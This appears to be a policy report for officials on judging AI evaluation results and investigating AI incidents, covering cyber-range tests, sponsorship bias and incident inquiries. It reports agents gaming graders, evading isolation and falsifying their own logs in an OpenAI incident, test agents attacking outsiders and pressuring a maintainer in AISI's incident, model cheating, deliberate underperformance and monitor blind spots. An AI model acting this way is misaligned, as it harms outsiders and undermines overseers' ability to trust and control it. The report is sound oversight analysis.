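Bak-Coleman compares AI evaluation with the oil, tobacco and drug industries. The evidence is strongest for drugs, because researchers can compare many studies that manufacturers paid for with many others. A review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference.

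A sponsor can make its drug look better without falsifying anything, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Similarly, an AI evaluator could make a dangerous model look less capable by giving it a small token budget, while still reporting every attempt accurately.

The comparison is closest for evaluations that developers commission. It applies less to METR, whose donors didn't make the models it tests. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks might even prefer alarming results. Funders could study the effect directly by having paid and unpaid evaluators test the same models and comparing their methods and scores.

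### Who can stop a bad result

Anthropic has divided its outside evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

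This is better than METR's arrangement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which the report needed OpenAI's approval. Evaluators at Anthropic's middle level can also publish without approval, though they see less. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic could remove dangerous detail from a review it commissions without having the power to block the whole report. Suppose SecureBio carried out ten reviews and Anthropic allowed it to publish only the eight favourable ones. Each could be accurate, but a minister who read all eight would still get too favourable an impression. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing a list of every review it commissions, including those whose results it keeps private.

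## When is a test result reliable enough to guide policy?

An evaluator with no ties to any developer can still be wrong. Before an official acts on a result, she needs to know whether the test measured the right ability, whether the evaluators tried hard enough to bring it out, and what people could do without the model. The evaluators should also say how uncertain the result is, and another team that repeats the test should get a similar answer. The model should not have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

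Few results meet all these conditions, and a government doesn't always need them to. It can sensibly tell organisations to repair their servers faster even if a test exaggerated the danger, because doing so imposes little burden. It needs stronger evidence to stop a company from releasing a model, because the burden is far greater.

### What happened in Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the network that two OpenAI models broke into in AISI's tests, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the network's defences included a central sign-in system for employees, a separate computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

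The models had to take control of the research section without a login. According to Mathur, AISI gave the models no internet access, so they couldn't look up a published attack or download a new tool. The two successful models worked out how the machines communicated and drew on detailed knowledge of operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

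| Model | Result | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None |

All three models ran with their cyber safeguards off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) notes.

### Did it test the right ability?

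The test's designers wanted models to break into the machines at the edge of the network first and then work inwards. A misconfigured router let the models skip that stage and go straight to the protected internal services, including the servers that manage logins. AISI therefore describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", a term for tests in which the attacker is already inside the network.

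The test measured what the models can do after an attacker has got in, but not whether the models could have got in by themselves. Many organisations will still want to know what models can do from that point, because a stolen login or an employee who opens the wrong attachment can give an attacker the same access.

It is fair to say that the models broke into the network, even though they did so through a badly configured router. Real networks contain such mistakes, and finding one is arguably what a good attacker does. AISI had planted no route, so the models had to find one the designers had not prepared. But the test provides no evidence about the stage they skipped, because they never had to attempt it.

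Failures can mislead in the same way. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range focused on operational technology (the equipment that controls industrial machinery). AISI explained that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-type systems, so the result did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. An official who saw only the failure might conclude that the model couldn't attack a power station.

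Difficulty labels such as "hard" also need checking. On the FrontierCyber challenges from Irregular, the private evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" tasks, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, according to Irregular. If the labels matched how difficult the tasks are for models, both models' scores should fall from easy to hard. The results are still useful for comparing the two models, but a model that solves 39% of hard challenges may solve a smaller share of medium ones.

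### Did the evaluators try hard enough?

A model's success at a task shows that the evaluators made enough effort, at least for that task. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the Zero Energy results, and it calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

That description is right about the models' ability, but readers can easily misapply it to the danger a real company faces. The faulty start and the absence of defenders made the attack easier than many real ones would be. Even a model more capable than the test showed could fail against a company with a good security team.

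GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows only that it was weaker than its successors on that network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, in other tests without cyber safeguards, the same model found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems.

The way evaluators count successes can also change the impression a report gives. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. The 64% figure matters more if an attacker can retry for a few dollars, because he needs only one success. The 27% figure is a better estimate of how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

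Token budgets matter most when a report compares old and new models. In its results from the earlier ranges, AISI gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, up to 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview had up to 100 million. These generations can be compared fairly only up to 10 million tokens, because the older models' performance beyond that is unknown.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

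A few disputed attempts at long tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. That estimate may be too low, since a model that copied an answer might have been able to find it honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. METR had also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two higher figures show little more than that the result is above that limit.

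Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring rule and covered under the others. METR was right to publish all three figures, because if it had published only one, its choice of scoring rule would have decided whether the safeguards applied.

Evaluators also have to find the cheating, and nobody could read the full record of every run on a test as long as Zero Energy. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work, pick out the parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the record. Evaluators should report how much of the record people read and how they chose those parts.

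### What could people do without the model?

Zero Energy does not answer the minister's question about less skilled thieves, because AISI did not compare novices with and without access to a model.

Hong and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in biology in February 2026. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

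That measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, and it showed no significant difference between the groups. About four people (5.2%) completed the sequence in the AI group, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet.

The result is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would still have had about a 70% chance of finding no significant difference.

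The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely.

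The larger problem is that developers have released several generations of models since the trial, so its results can't show what a novice could do with the newer ones. Zero Energy tested current models but, unlike the trial, had no comparison group. A government worried about novices needs trials that researchers repeat with new models, using the same tasks and a new comparison group each time.

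The tasks should also be easier. For the benefits agency, researchers could choose a simple network that about 30% of novices can break into using only the internet. With about 75 people in each group, they would detect a doubling to 60% almost every time.

A comparison between a model and people depends partly on how hard the people try. ARC Prize, which tests whether players can work out unfamiliar games, paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The bonus gave participants a reason to keep trying. If they had got bored and given up early, the model would have looked better by comparison.

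### Many runs, one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are strong evidence that it can break into Zero Energy again. GPT-6 Astra's results are nearly as strong, although AISI left out a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault interrupted. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the success rate from 100% to 92%, which makes no practical difference.

But all 23 successes were on the same network. Running the attack another hundred times would give a more precise success rate for Zero Energy, but no better idea of how many other networks the models could break into. AISI would need to test the models on a variety of networks to learn that, which would be expensive because each one takes so long to build.

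The same limit applies to claims about the speed of progress. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as finding "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". That may be true, but the ranges that models solved in April and December are different tests, so they can't be used to measure a rate of improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network where the two newer models succeeded is better evidence, though it shows only a single step of progress.

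### What Zero Energy shows about real organisations

The test supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, can take control of one small Windows network, starting inside it without a login or human help. They will probably succeed in most attempts. The network had good technical defences, but its security updates dated from before September 2026, one Windows protection was off and nobody was monitoring it.

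The test doesn't show that the models could get in from the internet, or measure what share of real networks they could break into. As Peter Haigh of the NCSC said, it also provides no evidence that they could evade a capable security team. The median run lasted 15 hours for one model and almost two days for the other. That would have given a team on duty around the clock some time to notice, but not a small organisation that nobody monitors over a weekend.

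Help Net Security also notes that Zero Energy, unlike a typical company, had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. It is unclear whether these differences make the test too easy or too hard. Old equipment and careless users would give an attacker more ways in, but an employee might also report something odd, and cloud services would change the attack altogether. The models also had a single goal, while a thief at the benefits agency would still have to find the payment records and get them out.

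Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine reports his view that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. This is a reasonable judgement, but AISI could not have reached it from Zero Energy alone, because it also depends on what the NCSC knows about British companies.

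He also predicted that open-weight models would probably match the Astra models during 2027, because AISI's work suggested that open models were four to six months behind the best closed ones. AISI had warned that its measurement couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability. The prediction would still hold if the gap grew to 14 months, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and an open model would then match it in November 2027. It would fail if the developers of open models couldn't reproduce the advance at all, or chose not to publish it.

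Officials should read the original report, because press accounts can get basic facts wrong. Mathur's article, for example, describes Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI used those words for The Last Ones, the easier range that a model completed in April.

### Did the model know it was a test?

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or hold back an ability it would use elsewhere. It often has plenty of clues that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

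Recognising a test affects successes and failures differently. A model can't get the right password by pretending to break into a network, so the Astra results would still be evidence of ability even if the model recognised the test. But they could be less reliable as evidence of willingness, because a model that readily attacks a network after noticing that the company is fictional might refuse to attack a real one.

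Failure on a test is less reliable evidence of a model's ability, because a model that deliberately underperforms looks much like one that lacks the ability. AISI studied this problem with an auditing game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried ten methods of identifying them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from the others. Training an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration usually brought out its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

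Models trained to underperform may behave differently from models that decide to hold back by themselves, so the game doesn't show how often models decide to do this. But an evaluator can't rule out deliberate underperformance just because the model appeared to try. A report that a model can't do something dangerous should explain how the evaluators checked for underperformance and whether the developer let them train the model.

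### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

The national institutes have tested models together to see whether their results are repeatable. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and whether the model invented facts when answering from a supplied text. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. Techniques for running the model more efficiently could also change them, so two institutes may believe they are testing the same model when one is using a compressed version.

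The second exercise, in February 2025, involved more countries, two open-weight models and ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. They tested the same models on the same types of harm in each language. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm.

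Some of this variation came from the marking. The institutes used both a language model and people to judge the answers, and the model was less reliable in some cases than in others. Translation caused problems too, because a request that sounds natural in English may sound odd in another language. So a lower safety score in Telugu could mean weaker safeguards, a worse translation or worse marking. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human markers.

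A third exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, covered AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants used public tests and a mixture of open and closed models, and they focused on problems of method rather than scores. Their work therefore helps evaluators design better tests, but it doesn't give officials a standard margin of error to apply to other reports.

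In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same games differed widely depending on the software used to test it. At its highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models and 98.6% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. At the low effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

Both scores are correct. The score from the standard software is better for comparing two companies' models, while the higher score is closer to what a well-equipped user could achieve. But if one institute reported 63% and another 99%, a minister might think they disagreed about the model when they had only connected it to different software.

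A joint report is weaker evidence than two separate ones. In July 2026, AISI and the American centre CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Working together lets each team catch the other's mistakes, but if both use the same tasks and scoring software, they can share an error. A second team that builds its own test provides a stronger check.

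Irregular's work gives the Zero Energy result some support. On its long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, and AISI also found GPT-6 Astra to be the stronger model. But Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 of its shorter medium and hard challenges at least once, while GPT-6 Astra later solved 20 of 22. The difference may come from chance, or from changes to the tasks or the number of attempts. It is a good reason not to rank models on a single set of scores.

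### Secrecy and peer review

When evaluators keep part of a test secret, as they do with classified work, outsiders can't repeat that part or find its mistakes.

Security is rarely a good reason to withhold everything about a test. An evaluator can usually publish the number of attempts, the budget, the scoring rule and how often the model failed without revealing the tasks. Publishing the budget might tell an attacker how much to spend, but AISI published the tokens and cost of the Zero Energy runs, so it evidently thought the benefit outweighed that risk. An official should be more suspicious of a report that omits these figures than of one that omits the attack itself.

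Evaluators can make secret tests easier to check by dividing the tasks at random and publishing half. If a model's scores on the two halves are similar, outsiders who have examined the published tasks have some reason to trust the secret ones. The published half would soon become useless for testing new models, though, because developers could train on it. This method also isn't suitable for tasks too dangerous to publish.

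Evaluators can also publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks and the scoring rule before the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the evaluator later shows them to a parliamentary committee or a court, anyone can confirm that they have not been changed. This proves only that the test stayed the same, not that it was a good test.

In ordinary peer review, independent specialists examine a paper before a journal publishes it. Some of AISI's work goes through this process, including its study of how AI models persuade people, which *Science* published in December 2025. But journals usually take months, and officials deciding how to respond to a new cyber model can't wait that long. AISI published the Zero Energy report itself. The NCSC and the security company SpecterOps had both contributed to the network, which probably made it more realistic, but neither would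 therefore be an independent reviewer of the result.

For urgent findings, it seems better to publish first, say clearly that nobody independent has reviewed the work, and have outside specialists examine it over the following weeks. Reviewers with security clearance, perhaps from an allied institute, could examine the secret parts and publish a short statement of what they saw and whether they agreed. The public would still have to trust these reviewers, but they would have less reason to overlook mistakes in somebody else's work.

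### A checklist for officials

An official who receives a test report could ask these questions about it:

- What exactly do the evaluators claim, and did the model have to do all of it in the test?
- Which version of the model did they use, and were its safeguards on?
- How many attempts and tokens did the model get, and was it still improving when the test stopped?
- What can people do without the model, and how do the evaluators know?
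- How many different tasks or networks did they use, and what margin of error do they give?
- How did they look for cheating, and how much does the score change under another scoring rule?
- If the model failed, what did they do to check that it wasn't holding back?
- Has another team found the same thing with a test of its own?
- What have they withheld, and has anyone outside the team examined it?
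- Would the decision change if the true figure were at the other end of the margin of error?

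## Who investigates AI security incidents, including those caused by testing?

The organisation whose AI systems caused an incident usually investigates it, and it also decides whether outsiders can take part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited researchers to study the incident. About two weeks after the break-in, Britain's AISI had to investigate itself because agents it was testing had acted against real people.

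An investigator has to reconstruct a single event from logs, interviews and the affected systems, whereas an evaluator chooses the task, sets the budget and can repeat the test. Meanwhile, the people who know most about the incident are busy containing the damage, and the developer holds most of the records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but did not learn that OpenAI's agents were probably involved until OpenAI told it four days later.

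### What OpenAI asked METR to do

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research would spend two days at OpenAI's offices and answer seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

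According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The terms of their investigation excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. These are probably the questions a government would most want answered.

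### Two days became six

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 when they asked for more. It had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full set of messages between the agents arrived late on the last day.

On a second visit, the researchers tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the sender of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the researchers back a third time and gave them many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the researchers drew another 100 messages, they could identify the likely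 sender of 99.

The researchers learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The ones they found were all small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They would have missed the falsification if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, but nobody could have forced it to.

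### What METR found and could not check

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test's developers estimate that this fault affects 30–40% of its target programs. The agents had also worked out a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the marking software would check their method, a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

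METR's explanation suggests that evaluators need to remove impossible tasks as well as protect answer keys better, because impossible tasks lead capable agents to look for ways to cheat. Better protection might have been enough if the agents had been trying to get answers.

METR couldn't test this explanation by experiment, which would have meant giving the agents a solvable task and seeing whether they still cheated. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

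The team also had far too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

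OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

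METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as a reader pointed out on LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. But the reader went too far in saying that nobody could call it independent "in any sense". METR published an explanation that differed from the early accounts, and listed the report's weaknesses in enough detail for readers to discount the findings where necessary.

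### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It has 37 pages to METR's 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI examined events going back to May, while METR worked mainly on the week of the attack.

OpenAI describes several occasions when its staff could have acted sooner:

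| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline |
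| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity |

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the agents' communications were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models didn't behave as their developer intended) as of security.

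These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. But an outsider would still want to ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue in June, and ask their managers who approved the restart on 7 July. METR's terms didn't allow it to investigate either decision, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the agents did on the affected networks (OpenAI, 2026). This technical work is useful, but it is different from investigating whether managers made a bad decision.

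### When AISI's own test went wrong

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system that colleagues were using for a cyber test. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so there were far fewer than 19 separate incidents.

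In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

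AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. AISI admits it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

### New controls and the remaining risk

The pause was short for at least some of AISI's work. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra by the time OpenAI released the model in early September, about five weeks after the incident.

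In August AISI promised to control more closely what agents can reach on the internet, and said staff would have to justify any access instead of allowing it by default. It also promised monitoring that could flag or block an action during a test, and extra checks that agents could solve each task as intended. On 1 October AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Cutting off the internet completely, as in Zero Energy, protects outsiders well but makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker can go online.

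Mistakes in setting up a test are still possible, as Zero Energy's misconfigured router showed. That mistake affected only a simulated network, but a similar one in a test with internet access could affect other people.

Giving the models better information also does little to restrain them. In October AISI published experiments in which researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express (2026), the model attacked just as often, sometimes after agreeing that an attack would be harmful. AISI found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. The experiments covered only cybersecurity, and the models may have suspected that they were still in a test. But the results suggest that evaluators should rely on network controls rather than on a model's judgement about whether a target is real.

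Monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack seem justified. Both statements can be true if another monitor would have caught the attack.

AISI also said it intended METR to carry out an independent review and was still discussing what the review would cover. So AISI, like OpenAI, chose its own reviewer and could negotiate the review's scope.

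### How air-accident investigators work

One LessWrong reader wanted AI companies to offer "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents in the United States. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and aircraft makers.

| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| How does the investigation start? | OpenAI invites METR | The law requires it |
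| Who chooses the questions? | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | The NTSB |
| How do investigators get evidence? | They ask OpenAI for it | They take charge of the wreckage and can legally demand records and testimony |
| Who controls the published report? | METR writes it, but OpenAI can remove non-public information | The NTSB |
| Can investigators punish anyone? | No | No |

Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts. This gives a mechanic who made a mistake less reason to hide it. The aircraft's manufacturer usually helps with the investigation because its engineers know the aircraft best, but the board decides what caused the accident.

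A similar body for AI could answer the questions that OpenAI and METR left out, and METR would no longer have to worry that a harsh report might keep it from being invited back. The body could also compare incidents at different organisations. Someone investigating both OpenAI and AISI would quickly have noticed the tasks that agents couldn't complete, or thought they couldn't, and could have warned other evaluators.

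It could also set standards for the records that developers keep, much as aviation rules require flight recorders. OpenAI's transcripts didn't include action times, so METR had to estimate them from clues in the text. Its estimates were usually accurate to within seconds, but a few were out by hours. A rule requiring developers to record the time of every action would have saved the investigators much of this work.

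The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the developers' products were. A public body that had seen the records could disprove this, which a developer can't easily do with its own report.

### Incidents that nobody reports

An AI agent can break into a system without anyone noticing, whereas an air crash is hard to hide. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light. An investigator would therefore need a rule requiring organisations to report incidents, and those organisations would need monitoring good enough to notice them.

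METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. It would prefer independent researchers to do this work or at least review it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies besides the Hugging Face incident, so a public investigator would have to choose among them.

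The British government has taken a step towards this. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, and make sure somebody could properly review serious AI incidents. Swaelens said the result would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incident".

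A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent acts without permission against someone outside the organisation running it. That would cover both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, whether or not anyone was harmed. Near misses are harder to define. OpenAI's alert of 27 June looks like one in hindsight, but staff who saw no need to stop the run might not have thought it worth reporting. Confidential reporting could help. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

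### Trade secrets, lawsuits and other agencies

Developers could object that investigators would see their trade secrets. This concern is real. OpenAI removed information from METR's report about how it had trained and used the internal model, though METR still published 91 pages. On-site work and a redacted public report would protect most secrets, as they can in an evaluation. The main change would be that the investigator, not the developer, decided whether a detail was necessary to explain the incident. Developers would need a quick way to challenge that decision, because publication can't be undone.

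Lawsuits are a harder problem. If an OpenAI employee tells a safety investigator why she let the June run continue, someone harmed by the later attack might use her words in court. Her lawyer would probably tell her to say as little as possible. The aviation approach would help, but it mustn't let a negligent company escape responsibility. Regulators and courts should still be able to collect their own evidence, without relying on what employees told the investigator.

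Cybersecurity agencies might also see a new investigator as a rival. The NCSC already helps British organisations respond to serious attacks, and the police investigate computer crime. They mostly need to know how an intruder got in and how to remove them. They have less experience of working out why an AI agent attacked someone its operators had never mentioned. The agencies could handle the emergency while the investigator studied the agent's training, the test and the decisions that led to the attack.

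Responding to an attack can conflict with investigating it. A responder may want to wipe a machine that an investigator needs to examine. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the model behind the attack, but this prevented METR from experimenting with it. An agreed rule could require organisations to preserve the model and its records, and to let investigators use them in a secure environment once the danger has passed.

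AISI has the most suitable technical staff in Britain, but it shouldn't run the investigations, because its own tests can cause the incidents. It could lend experts to a separate body, except when AISI itself was under investigation. The Commons committee's proposed regulator would not be ideal either, since investigators might have to ask whether the regulator had missed something.

The new body would also need a firm legal basis. In 2022 the United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order to study major cyber incidents. It published a highly critical report on Microsoft in 2024, although it had no power to demand evidence. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

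## How do findings change national policy?

A test report has no legal force, so it changes policy only if a minister, a regulator, a legislature or the developer acts on it. AISI says it puts its research to use by keeping decision-makers informed, turning findings into standards and protocols, and helping developers fix their models. Governments can also publish guidance, pass laws and enforce existing ones.

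### The routes from a finding to a decision

| Route | Typical speed | Who can see it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Hours to days | Only the people in the room, unless somebody publishes it | AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026 |
| Change by the developer | Days to weeks | Often only the developer and the tester | OpenAI's repair of the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found, within one business day by OpenAI's account |
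| Official guidance | Days to weeks | Everyone, but nobody can easily see who follows it | The National Cyber Security Centre's advice after Zero Energy |
| Technical standard | Months to years | The final text is public, but much of the drafting is not | European standards for high-risk AI, which the Commission requested in 2023 and which missed a 2025 deadline |
| Legislation | Usually a year or more | Bills and debates are public, but much of the lobbying is not | California's SB 53 |
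| Enforcement | Months to years | The decision is public, but most of the investigation is not | The European Commission's fine on X, two years after it opened the case |

The fastest ways for findings to have an effect tend to leave the least public evidence. Judging AISI only by the laws it has influenced would miss most of its work, including findings that led developers to fix flaws before release. But a developer can undo a fix without telling anyone, whereas a government has to repeal a law publicly.

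It is hard to show that a finding caused a policy decision. If the decision cites the finding, that is good evidence that the finding played a part. If the decision came after the finding but doesn't cite it, something else may explain the decision, such as an attack in the news.

AISI's letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham is a rare public example of a briefing. De Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November 2026, and the next day Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the letter said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It also said that AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

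Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The letter clearly shaped what he told MPs, because he quoted it, but it is less clear whether the letter led to the committee. The Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a serious cyber-attack the week before, and Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Either could have persuaded him to set up the committee without the letter.

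### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

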